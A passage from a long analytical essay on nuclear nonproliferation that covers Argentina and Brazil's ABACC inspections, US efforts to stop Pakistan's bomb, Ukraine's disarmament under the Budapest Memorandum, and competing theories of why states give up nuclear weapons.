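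### Explanations and dates

ABACC made its first inspections in about 1992. By then the two countries had settled the river dispute, signed a nuclear agreement, cooperated during a war, and shown each other their secret plants. The inspections confirmed an existing peace and made it visible to foreigners. Any explanation of the rapprochement has to account for events that began in 1979.

The return to civilian rule came too late to explain how cooperation began, since two generals ended the river dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. It better explains the later steps. Figueiredo's government would not support a joint renunciation of explosions in 1984, and Sarney depended too much on the army to accept inspections. Brazil's democratic constitution of 1988 limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and Collor, the first directly elected president in decades, closed most of the parallel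 programme. Renouncing the bomb and letting Argentines into military plants required a president who could overrule the officers running them.

The two countries' scientists and engineers had been in contact much longer. Cosentino, who ran the Argentine power station at Atucha, hosted a Brazilian engineer there in 1973 and a delegation from Brazil's war college in 1974. He told the delegation that cooperation would answer "malicious" accusations about a bomb. The heads of the two nuclear commissions knew each other from the IAEA's board of governors, and Marzo and his Argentine counterparts had met on a training course.

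Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director of ABACC, told Dunlap that trust began among engineers and technicians and then reached the politicians, so she doubted that other countries could copy the agency. Her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto thought parts of it could work even in the Middle East. Engineers made a common accounting system possible within about a year, but they could not make the governments adopt one. Nazareth, who led Brazil's nuclear commission, tried to keep the Argentines out.

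Trade between the two countries was modest in the 1970s, so it cannot have caused much of their nuclear cooperation. It increased sevenfold in the five years after they founded ABACC. Goldemberg and colleagues write that negotiators treated the ABACC agreement as a precondition for Mercosur, the common market with Paraguay and Uruguay. The dates support this only loosely. The presidents announced the inspections in November 1990, but the four countries signed the Mercosur treaty in March 1991, four months before Argentina and Brazil signed the ABACC agreement at Guadalajara. Economic weakness probably mattered more than economic integration. Finance ministries in both countries regarded the nuclear programmes as expensive and a deterrent to foreign investors. Menem and Collor had both won election by promising to end inflation, so they had good reason to remove a source of suspicion abroad.

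The strongest claims for trust between leaders concern Alfonsín and Sarney. Mallea and colleagues argue that the presidents' meetings built empathy that prevented crises over Pilcaniyeu and Cachimbo. Their evidence comes largely from a 2012 conference at which former officials discussed the declassified cables. The editors warn that these officials tended to make the cooperation sound smoother than the documents show. Ricupero called the friendship sincere but also said that the presidents communicated only occasionally and had no common language.

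Warm relations between presidents can explain why Argentina stayed calm in 1986, but not the 1990 agreement. Alfonsín and Sarney never agreed on inspections in four years of friendship, while Menem and Collor agreed on them within a year of Collor taking office.

The most persuasive explanation begins with how little the two countries feared each other. Mallea and colleagues conclude that they were not in a security dilemma, a spiral in which each side arms because it fears the other's preparations. Neither could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, neither had built its programme mainly in response to the other, and both saw foreign restrictions as a greater threat. The river settlement removed their main quarrel, and outside suspicion gave the two foreign ministries a common interest in proving that their programmes were peaceful. Inspections became possible only under civilian presidents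 who controlled their armed forces and needed foreign approval.

### The Additional Protocol and the submarine

By 2018 Argentina and Brazil had still not accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights. Goldemberg and colleagues called the Protocol perhaps the greatest threat to ABACC. They argued that inspectors would act almost as intelligence agents, with access to non-nuclear as well as nuclear sites. This would spread mistrust and make ABACC irrelevant, as they think happened to Euratom. They also feared that one country might sign without the other.

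Carlos Feu Alvim and Olga Mafra, two of the article's three authors, had been senior officials of ABACC, so they had an interest in defending it. They and their co-author concede that its system cannot give assurance that there are no undeclared plants. This gap is serious because the plants that worried other governments in the early 1980s, at Pilcaniyeu and in the Brazilian navy's laboratories, were undeclared. In 2004, the Additional Protocol obliged South Korea to disclose its secret enrichment experiment. The three suggest that ABACC could search for undeclared work less intrusively, by wiping surfaces in areas open to visitors and testing the samples for tiny traces of nuclear material. Such tests are very sensitive, but they work only in places that inspectors know to visit.

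Part of the resistance to the Protocol comes from Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine, which was the official reason for the navy's enrichment work. In their negotiations, Argentina and Brazil insisted on keeping the right to nuclear propulsion. The four-party agreement is stricter about naval fuel than the standard IAEA agreement that South Korea is using for its submarines. Its special procedures apply only while the fuel is in use for propulsion, so inspectors keep some means of confirming that nobody has diverted it.

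In 2018 these procedures were still to be worked out. Inspectors would need to know that the fuel was in the reactor without learning how the reactor worked or where the submarine was. Goldemberg and colleagues also worried that the two nuclear programmes, roughly comparable during ABACC's first two decades, were becoming unequal. If that continues, Argentine inspectors will increasingly be checking a larger neighbour with a naval reactor, which Argentina lacks.

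## Pakistan and Ukraine: pressure that failed and a promise that was broken

Of the historical cases, Pakistan's most closely resembles South Korea's. Both governments negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant in the early 1970s. The United States pressed both to cancel, offered both something in return and raised its objections with the French government. France delivered a working plant to neither. South Korea has never built a bomb, but Pakistan tested one in May 1998.

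Zulfikar Ali Bhutto became Pakistan's leader after the country lost the 1971 war with India. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified documents, he secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons about five years before President Carter took office, which puts the decision in early 1972. He opened talks with a French firm in 1973, a year before India's nuclear test.

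India's 1974 nuclear test made it harder for Bhutto to stop Pakistan's weapons programme. Early in 1977 the American ambassador, Henry Byroade, described to the new secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, how the American response to the test had looked to Bhutto (*Telegram From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State*). The United States had taken a public position on the test only when reporters asked, and a few months later Henry Kissinger went to New Delhi and acknowledged India's predominance in the region. Byroade thought Bhutto had concluded that Washington could live with an Indian bomb and perhaps respected India more for it.

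Bhutto also let Pakistanis know that the French plant had more to do with national security and prestige than with electricity. The purchase was popular, so he could no longer cancel it quietly.

### The offer of aircraft

On 19 February 1976 a senior State Department official asked Pakistan's ambassador, Yaqub Khan, to have his government reconsider the French plant and a heavy water plant it wanted from West Germany (State Department, *Telegram 40475 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan*, 1976). A month later President Ford told Bhutto that sensitive plants under national control would raise suspicions, whatever assurances Bhutto gave (Ford, *Letter from Ford to Bhutto, 19 March 1976*, 1976). France had handed over the plans the day before. Bhutto complained about the timing, and Byroade agreed that the United States was imposing tougher standards retroactively. But Washington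 had also made its first demand to South Korea months after the Koreans signed, so lateness alone can't explain why Bhutto held out.

On 9 July Kissinger met his advisers, several of whom had worked on the Korean case. The transcript, the State Department's *Pakistani Reprocessing Issue* (1976), shows that they doubted the plant had a civilian purpose. It was four times the size of the one France had offered South Korea, and Pakistan's only power reactor was a small Canadian one that could not burn the recovered plutonium. Philip Habib said that Bhutto wanted to build a bomb. Kissinger answered, "If you were in his place you would do the same thing."

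American officials had much less to threaten Bhutto with than they had when they pressed Park. The United States had lifted a ten-year arms embargo only in February 1975. Pakistan had since made 43 requests for arms, and the two governments had signed agreements on 21. Kissinger saw no leverage in interrupting something Washington was not giving anyway. Alfred Atherton, the assistant secretary for the region, pointed out that Bhutto could buy aircraft from Britain or France. The Export-Import Bank was unwilling to lend to Pakistan, so there was no large reactor loan to withhold. Myron Kratzer thought that Canada, which supplied the heavy water for Pakistan's existing reactor, had in some ways more leverage than the United States.

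Habib asked whether they could put together attractive inducements like those for South Korea. Kratzer replied that the Korean inducements had been "largely window dressing". Kratzer had taken part in the Korean talks, so his remark suggests that the energy offers of 1975 did little to make Park back down.

Kissinger's plan was to copy a West German agreement with Iran. France would sell Pakistan power reactors at once, put off the reprocessing plant for 15 to 25 years and then co-own it. The United States would supply some reactor components and favourable loans, and would offer Bhutto A-7 attack aircraft if he agreed. Two members of the National Security Council staff, Elliott and Oakley (1976), doubted in their memorandum *Kissinger's Interim Decisions Regarding Pakistan's Nuclear Acquisition* that either the incentive or the threat was big enough. France was already free to sell reactors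 to Pakistan. If Bhutto refused, he would lose only the A-7s, because Kissinger had ordered his officials to speed up all the other arms.

Kissinger visited Bhutto in Lahore in August, and the press reported the aircraft and the plant as a single bargain. Bhutto then told Byroade that he could not risk being accused of giving away Pakistan's long-term security for "a few airplanes" that would soon wear out. He offered to sign a side agreement accepting almost any extra safeguard on the plant if Washington separated the two issues, which in effect meant owning a plant he could not use. Byroade took the offer as a sign that Bhutto would give up the nuclear option to avoid a confrontation, but officials in Washington never seriously considered it.

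Kissinger told Yaqub Khan in September that he objected to possession of the plant itself, because a country that had it could always repudiate the agreement. He also warned that the Democrats, if they won in November, would like to "make a horrible example of somebody" and could not do it to the French. The State Department's *The Pakistan Nuclear Reprocessing Issue* (1976) shows that Kissinger could not tell where Bhutto stood. He had the impression that Bhutto might give way if Giscard moved first, but asked whether he had received "a gentlemanly putoff".

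### Two cut-offs and a French withdrawal

In early 1977 Byroade believed that Bhutto would back out of the contract after the coming election if the Americans let him do it quietly and painlessly. In April Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, proposed a package of fighter aircraft, economic aid, reactor fuel and finance for a French reactor. Carter was sceptical of most of it. The army overthrew Bhutto on 5 July, and four days later his successor, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, told the American embassy that an interim government could not take major decisions (the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State*).

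Whether Bhutto would have taken the package is unclear. He had once said that Pakistanis would "eat grass" to get the bomb, and Byroade did not know that Pakistan was pursuing another way to make the material. If Bhutto was ready to give up the French plant in 1976, it may have been because he thought he could do without it.

In September 1977 the Carter administration stopped development aid to Pakistan without announcing it. The Glenn Amendment required this for countries that imported reprocessing technology. By then France wanted to get out of its deal to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant. It proposed altering the plant to produce plutonium mixed with uranium, which could not be used in a weapon without further processing. Zia refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and in the first half of 1978 Giscard decided to cancel the deal. Pakistan announced its end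 on 23 August.

Because the French decision had given Washington what it had asked for, Vance told Pakistan on 2 October that aid could resume. The first agreements were worth $37 million, with $40 million of food aid ready to follow. Zia's government had promised nothing in return. When American officials asked for a private assurance in August, the minister of state for foreign affairs, Agha Shahi, called it a demand that no country would accept and said that Pakistan had an "unfettered right to do what it wishes".

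Four days after Vance's message, a State Department official told Senator John Glenn that Pakistan seemed to be trying to build centrifuges to enrich uranium.

### The route nobody was watching

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, in the Netherlands, then set up a network to buy the parts. Most were "dual-use" goods with ordinary industrial purposes, so no single order looked like part of a weapons programme. The Dutch suspected him of spying in 1975 but did not stop him. British officials noticed his attempts to buy the electrical inverters that centrifuges need, but they acted too late, and the Pakistanis soon learned to make their own.

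American analysts had assumed since 1974 that Pakistan would use plutonium. In April 1978 the CIA judged that if the French deal collapsed, the odds of any Pakistani explosive programme would "sharply diminish", and that even a very crude device was probably many years away. By January 1979 intelligence officials thought Pakistan had probably acquired all the technology critical to running an enrichment plant, and that export controls could now only "marginally complicate" its work.

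The United States and Britain still tried to stop the purchases through a secret diplomatic campaign, described in the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. In April 1979 Washington cut off aid again, this time over enrichment, under an amendment by Senator Stuart Symington. When Carter's envoy Gerard Smith toured European capitals that November, he found "little enthusiasm" for copying the American position.

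Supply denial kept Pakistan from getting the French plant. But it also had to block every component of the centrifuges, in several countries at once, and the campaign began after most of the critical technology had probably arrived.

### The Afghan war and the Pressler Amendment

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the second cut-off. Carter needed Pakistan and offered $400 million in aid. Zia dismissed the sum as "peanuts". He wanted more money and a guarantee against attack by India, which Carter would not give. CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now believed the United States was "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability".

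According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the Reagan administration justified its aid with a stated policy in 1983 that Pakistan would not need nuclear arms if it could buy enough conventional ones. The United States also sent weapons to the Afghan rebels through Pakistan, so American officials could not easily threaten to stop aid that they needed for their own war.

In July 1982 the United States sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia secretly with what Walters called "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's nuclear purchasing (the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*). The next year the State Department concluded that China had helped Pakistan produce fissile material and possibly design a weapon, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).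 Pakistan now had a second outside supporter, China, which did not object to its bomb.

*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) documents an argument inside the Reagan administration over whether to enforce the "red lines" it had set for Zia. In July 1987 American police arrested a Pakistani national, Arshed Pervez, on charges of illegal nuclear procurement. The National Security Archive (2013) reports that Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to cut military and economic aid and warned that anything less would look like "business as usual". Others in the administration disagreed, and the aid continued.

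Congress had tried to put pressure on Pakistan through the Pressler Amendment of 1985, which made aid and arms sales conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this until October 1990, when Bush no longer could. By then Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The resulting cut-off stopped the delivery of 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered, and Pressler (1995) told the Senate that they were still undelivered nearly five years later.

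Scholars disagree about when Pakistan first had a usable nuclear capability before 1990. Fair, in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, argues that it may have been a covert nuclear power as early as 1979. This seems too early, since American intelligence agencies estimated in January 1979 that a first device would take until 1982 and that the enrichment plant could not produce before then. Either way, a sanction that applied only once Pakistan had the bomb could punish it for building one but came too late to prevent it.

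India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed the same month. The US Congressional Research Service (2005) links the tests to the decline of sanctions as an American non-proliferation policy.

Not everyone considers American pressure on Pakistan a complete failure. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) argue in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* that Washington did more than is commonly thought. It tried to stop the programme, and when that failed it tried to prevent testing and the building of usable weapons. Bell (2023) lists the deals that kept Pakistan's arsenal opaque among the successes of American policy. Pakistan did hold off testing for years after it was probably able to test. It is hard to say how much of that restraint came from American pressure, because Pakistan had little need to test as long as India did not test again.

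### Why the lever did not move Pakistan

In July 1976 Kissinger said that the United States could "break Pakistan's back" because the Pakistanis had made the mistake of allying themselves with it. He didn't want to, because that would leave Pakistan at India's mercy. "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia," he told his advisers, adding that they could not deny Bhutto both a conventional and a nuclear defence.

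The United States never had both the will and the means to put pressure on Pakistan before Pakistan had the bomb. Carter was prepared to cut aid in 1977 and 1979, but there was little to cut. In the 1980s Pakistan received a great deal of aid, but the United States needed its help in the Afghan war. By the time Bush had a large aid programme to suspend and no longer needed Pakistan for the war, the bomb already existed. In South Korea in 1975, by contrast, the reactor loan was large, the French plant had not been built, and the Americans had no competing reason to let Park have it.

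Park saw a threat to the American alliance as a threat to South Korea's survival. No American troops defended Pakistan against India, and the United States had not saved Pakistan from defeat in 1971, in the war that mattered most to Pakistanis. Bhutto risked losing American money and aircraft if he ignored a warning, but he had never had the protection that Park feared losing.

Pakistan had a stronger motive than South Korea. Park feared being abandoned, whereas Bhutto's country had already lost a war to India, which then showed it could make a bomb. In 1979 India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, told the Americans that if Pakistan prepared to test one he would act at once "to smash it". The only inducement that addressed this fear was the guarantee against India that Zia asked for. In 1977 Byroade had suggested a weaker step, that the United States support Pakistan's proposals at the UN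 for a nuclear-free South Asia and for guarantees to non-nuclear states, but he noted that Washington had not been forthcoming on either.

Promises that Pakistanis thought the United States had broken also made the offers harder to accept. Byroade reported privately during the negotiations that the charge of bowing to Washington had particular force in Pakistan because people remembered occasions, such as one 15 years earlier, in 1962, when the United States talked Pakistan into an unpalatable decision and then, in their view, "welched on implied commitments". The undelivered F-16s would have given Pakistanis a further example.

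### The weapons Ukraine inherited

In Ukraine the method worked at first. The government gave up all the nuclear weapons it had, but Russia, which had signed a promise in return to respect Ukraine's borders, invaded twenty years later.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Novyny.LIVE's *Budapest Memorandum at 31* (2025) puts it at about 176 intercontinental missiles with roughly 1,900 warheads, plus strategic bombers and smaller battlefield weapons. Ukraine sent the battlefield weapons to Russia in 1992 but hesitated over the rest. After a policy review in spring 1993, the Clinton administration stopped simply demanding that Ukraine give them up and began to mediate between Kyiv and Moscow. Euromaidan Press (2014) credits Ukraine's eventual decision to disarm to this involvement and to greater American flexibility in releasing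 disarmament funds.

The United States helped pay to dismantle Ukraine's missiles and silos. Under an agreement of January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads. Ukraine later gave Russia some of the bombers to settle gas debts. It ratified the NPT as a non-nuclear state on 16 November 1994, and on 5 December in Budapest it signed a memorandum on security assurances with the United States, Britain and Russia. France and China gave similar assurances separately. The last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996.

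In judging what Ukraine gave up, it matters that even Ukrainian media that regret the bargain accept that the country could not have kept usable weapons by itself. According to Novyny.LIVE, Russia controlled the launch codes, the command systems and the maintenance, and Ukraine could not technically have fired the missiles without them. 24 Kanal (2026), a Ukrainian broadcaster, adds that Ukraine was in a deep financial crisis and lacked the money and the complete industrial cycle needed to maintain and control the missiles alone.

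The argument shows that Ukraine had no working deterrent in 1994, but not that it could never have had one. Ukraine physically held the warheads and had inherited a large part of the Soviet missile industry, so in time its engineers might have replaced the Russian controls. They would have needed years, a great deal of money, and a government able to defy both Washington and Moscow while its economy was collapsing. Realistically, Ukraine could withhold only its consent to the weapons' removal. This gave it some leverage, because the Americans badly wanted the Soviet arsenal in one country's hands, but the leverage shrank each year as the weapons aged.

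### What the four governments signed

In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's "independence and sovereignty and the existing borders", to refrain from force and economic coercion, and not to use nuclear weapons against it except in narrow circumstances. If Ukraine suffered aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", they would seek help for it from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. If a question arose about any of these commitments, the four countries "will consult".

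The three powers did not promise to send troops or arms, and Ukraine gave up its weapons partly in return for promises it already had. In each of the first five paragraphs, the powers "reaffirm" a commitment. Much of what they reaffirm was already in the UN Charter, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 or their general pledges to NPT members.

The Budapest Memorandum's English title refers to "assurances", while the equally valid Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that mean "guarantees". 24 Kanal calls this a linguistic trap and says the Americans avoided "guarantee" because the Senate would have had to ratify one and would not have done so in 1994. The difference probably misled the Ukrainian public more than Ukraine's negotiators, who had asked for guarantees and did not get them. None of the three versions contains a duty to defend Ukraine.

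### 2014, 2022 and the price of the next promise

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and sent forces into eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provides for, and Russia refused. That October Ukraine registered the document with the UN, almost twenty years after signing it. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain have sent Ukraine large amounts of help but maintain that the memorandum does not oblige them to fight. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, said in 2018 that Ukraine had received "assurances, not security guarantees", according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine must receive effective security guarantees, not ones like Budapest Memorandum* (2026).

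Ukrainian officials now treat the memorandum as a warning to other states. In December 2025 the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Ukraine trusted its army and weapons, not empty promises (LB.ua, 2025). A year later, on a day when Russian missiles struck Kyiv, he said that if Russia gained from its aggression, the world would in effect be rewarding states for holding nuclear weapons and penalising them for giving them up (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). His ministry asked what arguments were left to offer states that are expected to renounce their nuclear ambitions, according to UNN's *Why the Budapest Memorandum became a bitter lesson in Ukraine's history*.

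President Volodymyr Zelensky was blunter in an April 2026 interview, calling the exchange "a big mistake" and saying that Ukraine should have received at least NATO membership. He said the countries that asked for the concession should also have provided an umbrella, possibly a nuclear one (Haqqin.az, 2026). He complained that Russia was attacking Ukraine with strategic aircraft that Ukraine had handed over.

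These officials are negotiating for binding guarantees, so they have a strong reason to stress the damage. Evidence that another government has changed its nuclear policy because of Ukraine is harder to find. The Khaleej Times commentary *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) argues that officials in Tehran, Pyongyang and Seoul are watching. It reports that Iranian hardliners have promoted a bill to leave the NPT since American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, and that several lawmakers called for withdrawal in October. But Iran has been bombed while a member of the treaty, which gives its hardliners a more direct reason to leave than Ukraine's experience does. In South Korea, support for a national bomb is about the same as it was in 2022.

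The clearest effect of Russia's invasion so far is on which security guarantees states will accept. Sweden responded by seeking a treaty guarantee from NATO, and has shown little interest in a bomb. Ukraine itself is asking for legally binding guarantees and a strong army. Assurances like those in the Budapest Memorandum, which required almost nothing of its signatories, have probably lost most of their value in persuading states to give up nuclear weapons. A state that could build a weapon will now ask for something closer to troops on its soil, and few protectors can offer that to many countries.

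It also matters which side delivers first. By June 1996 Ukraine had done its whole part and could not undo it. The other signatories had to keep their promises indefinitely, and Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if they broke them. The same problem has returned in the peace talks. In December 2025 American envoys offered Ukraine guarantees modelled on NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. In November 2026, after meeting President Putin in Shenzhen, Trump said he did not want to discuss security guarantees "because we got to get a deal first". Russia's terms for that deal include the rest of the Donbas, a cap on the size of Ukraine's army and a permanent bar on Ukraine joining NATO.

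## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the seven states, only Pakistan built a bomb. Ukraine gave up weapons it had inherited, and the other five stopped before building any. The table answers the five questions for each state, with Argentina and Brazil combined because they settled the matter jointly.

| Case | What did it fear? | What did others threaten? | What did others offer? | Who checked? | Did suppliers refuse? |
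|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1972–76 | A northern attack after American troops had left | Loss of reactor finance, and in 1976 probably the alliance | Fuel services, training, shows of military commitment | American officials and the IAEA | Yes: Canada, then France |
| Taiwan, 1966–88 | China, and abandonment by Washington | An end to American nuclear exports | Continued reactor sales and fuel | American teams, the IAEA and a CIA informant | Yes, often, but Canada sold the reactor |
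| Sweden, 1945–72 | A Soviet attack | Nothing explicit; access to American missiles was at risk | Cheap enriched uranium, missiles, a seat at disarmament talks | The IAEA, after Sweden joined the NPT | Partly: American export controls, too little heavy water |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1977–94 | Foreign restrictions more than each other | Tighter terms for nuclear trade | Better nuclear relations with Washington | Each other, through ABACC, and the IAEA | Yes, but both learned to enrich uranium anyway |
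| Pakistan, 1972–98 | India | Loss of aid and arms | Attack aircraft, then aid | American intelligence, from outside | Yes: France, but centrifuge parts got through |
| Ukraine, 1991–96 | Russia | Little on record beyond diplomatic pressure | Money, reactor fuel, security assurances | Russia, which received the warheads | Does not apply |

American officials mostly threatened to stop selling or lending things. The only ally they may have threatened to abandon outright was South Korea.

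### Whether the programmes ended without supply denial

All five states that gave up their programmes were refused something important by at least one supplier, though these refusals mattered much more in some cases than in others.

France's refusal to supply a reprocessing plant was probably necessary to get South Korea to cancel the purchase. Park's government would not cancel while it expected to receive the plant, and gave way within weeks of learning that Giscard was withholding approval. Washington had to persuade France to refuse. Choi and Lee describe how France, which was still asking for American missile technology in the autumn of 1975, then helped to complete the export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines did not ban sales of reprocessing plants, so Giscard had to judge whether South Korea's purposes were peaceful. He decided against the Koreans while he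 wanted something from the Americans. Denying South Korea the plant therefore depended partly on an inducement to France.

Suppliers' refusal to sell played a secondary role in Taiwan. It kept a large reprocessing plant off the island, but INER could still build a small one with ordinary equipment. American demands, backed by an informant's evidence, ended the programme in 1988.

In Sweden too, refusing supplies probably mattered less than selling fuel. A shortage of heavy water slowed the work, but American export controls at first pushed the Swedes towards reactors that suited a weapons programme. Cheap American uranium later drew them away from those reactors.

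Supply denial was secondary at most in Argentina and Brazil, since both built enrichment plants without foreign approval. Foreign restrictions did give the two governments a reason to prove that their programmes were peaceful, so denial worked there mainly by changing what they wanted.

Pakistan lost its French plant much as South Korea did, but it made its weapons material another way. Supply denial played no part in Ukraine, because the weapons were already there.

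Refusal by suppliers was never enough to end a programme. Where it helped, it mostly caused a delay that others had to use. Erlander used the delay to persuade his party, and the CIA used it to recruit Chang.

### Threats to leave an ally

Scholars who agree that the United States restrained its allies disagree about how it did so. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that a state that depends on a protector's army will give up a weapons programme if the protector threatens to leave. Of these cases, South Korea in 1976 fits his argument best. Taiwan fits badly because American influence over its nuclear work continued after the defence treaty ended.

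Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, a largely archival study of American allies, objects that the argument is paradoxical. If fear of abandonment makes a state want a bomb, threatening to abandon it should make it want one more. The threat is also hard to carry out, because ending an American treaty involves Congress and several departments and alarms other allies. Lanoszka thinks such threats were less decisive in West Germany than scholars now presume, and that domestic politics better explains its decisions about the NPT.

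In principle, the fear of losing a protector can push a state towards a bomb if it expects the protector to leave whatever it does, or away from one if it expects the bomb itself to drive the protector out. Park had both fears, which may be why the Americans kept pairing warnings with shows of commitment. A threat to leave works only on a government that still believes it will be protected if it gives way.

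Lanoszka argues that alliances are better at keeping a state from starting a nuclear weapons programme than at ending one. Allies judge a guarantee mainly by the protector's conventional forces on or near their territory, because those forces can fight and would draw the protector into any war. A large unilateral withdrawal therefore makes an ally consider building nuclear weapons. The protector then has to repair a promise it has just damaged, and Lanoszka thinks its best remaining leverage is the ally's economic and technological dependence.

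A security guarantee cannot restrain people who do not believe they have one. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend to his country the nuclear umbrella it gave Japan. South Korea already had that umbrella, and American nuclear weapons on its soil as well. The ambassador complained to Washington of "ignorance at very senior government levels", but Carter was planning to take the American troops home, which gave South Koreans reason to doubt the guarantee.

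Stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory seems to add less than one might expect. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, found that an alliance with a nuclear-armed state does more to prevent armed conflict than stationing the weapons there. South Korea's restraint after 1991, when the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons but kept its troops there, is consistent with this.

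Lanoszka also assumes that an ally that begins nuclear work wants the technology and is not bluffing to get a better guarantee. He reasons that a bluff visible enough for the protector to notice might provoke the enemy, and that a state that distrusts its protector has little reason to expect it to respond as planned. Choi and Lee instead read Park as willing to stop in return for concessions. The disagreement matters because rewards are more likely to encourage new programmes if some governments start them in order to bargain. The Korean evidence partly supports both readings, because Park had about fifty people working on a warhead, which is a lot for a bluff, but he also bargained.

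Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, take a state's enemies into account. They argue that only very powerful states and weak states without a firm guarantee decide that the bomb is essential to their security. Pakistan was in the second group. Argentina and Brazil faced no grave threat, so on this theory neither had much reason to finish a weapon.

### Sanctions, trade, hedging and rewards

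Sanctions against a weapons programme that is already running usually fail. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found that they succeeded in three of 22 cases. The count appears in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of his book *Stopping the Bomb*.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that this low rate understates how well sanctions work, because leaders weigh the risk of sanctions before they begin. States that depend heavily on the United States therefore never start a programme, and the United States ends up punishing only governments that were already prepared to face sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares sanctions to traffic fines, which can only be judged by looking at the drivers who do not speed as well as at the tickets.

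Miller's theory predicts that imposed sanctions will work only on governments that misjudged the risk of being sanctioned. He thinks South Korea and Taiwan did, because they began their programmes before Congress passed sanctions laws in the 1970s. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he adds that the state must depend on the United States.

Taiwan's relapse is hard to reconcile with his argument. In 1987 Taiwan still depended on American fuel and arms, and Vance had threatened it in writing nine years earlier, yet INER started building another reprocessing facility. Perhaps INER's managers expected to keep it secret. Lanoszka also notes that Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so it is debatable how much other governments learned from the punishment of South Korea and Taiwan.

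Etel Solingen, another political scientist, offers an economic explanation. As Choi and Lee summarise it, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan held back from building nuclear weapons because they relied on a world market led by the United States and could have lost access to it. A country that trades little, like North Korea, can bear sanctions more easily. President Lee Jae Myung made almost the same argument in June 2026 when he said that South Korea's economy could not survive sanctions. Solingen's theory also fits Menem and Collor, who wanted foreign investment. It fits Park less well, because he ordered a weapons effort while his country was already growing through exports.

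Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) raises a different doubt, about whether these states stopped at all. It treats hedging, or keeping the option to build a bomb, as a strategy in its own right, so a government that cancels a programme may only be moving further from the bomb. Two cases fit this view. The CIA found in 1978 that Park's warhead designers had moved to conventional explosives, and Taiwan did laser research. Sweden moved further from the bomb than South Korea or Taiwan because it gave up the type of reactor its bomb had depended on.

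Rupal Mehta gives more weight to rewards, especially when they are backed by a threat of force. None of the cases in the table includes a recorded American threat of force, so they cannot be used to test that combination. The evidence they provide for rewards alone is mixed. Cheap fuel probably changed Sweden's choices, but Kratzer, who helped offer South Korea its rewards, thought they were largely window dressing.

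### What the statistics can bear

Statistical studies compare many countries at once, which should help to separate these explanations. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines such a comparison with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It found that states that receive security guarantees are less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect is statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, but it could still be small.

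Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* compares kinds of security commitment, including alliances and foreign nuclear weapons on a state's territory. According to Lanoszka, Reiter found that stationed troops can strengthen a commitment and curb proliferation. Reiter also argued that a threatened state may reject some commitments, such as foreign nuclear weapons, for fear of being drawn into another country's war.

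Miller studied a worldwide sample of countries between 1950 and 2000, using a new data set of American sanctions. He found that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions has deterred vulnerable states from starting nuclear weapons programmes.

Other results are mixed. Lanoszka cites one analysis in which states allied with a major power were less likely to consider or acquire nuclear weapons. In another, states with a nuclear-armed protector were about as likely as others to have a weapons programme, but less likely to take it far. A study that tested the robustness of earlier results found only a weak link between alliances and several measures of proliferation.

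One reason for the disagreement is that only about thirty states have considered nuclear weapons since 1945, so reclassifying a few of them can change a result. Researchers usually sort states by whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, but they disagree about where exploring ends and pursuit begins. Lanoszka reprints the dates from a much-used list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, revised in 2012, and warns that some of them are debatable.

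| Country | Weapons activity on the list | What the case histories suggest |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1959–78 | Warhead work from 1972, suspended in December 1976 |
| Taiwan | 1967–77 and 1987–88 | A project by 1966, and computer codes for simulating explosions during the gap |
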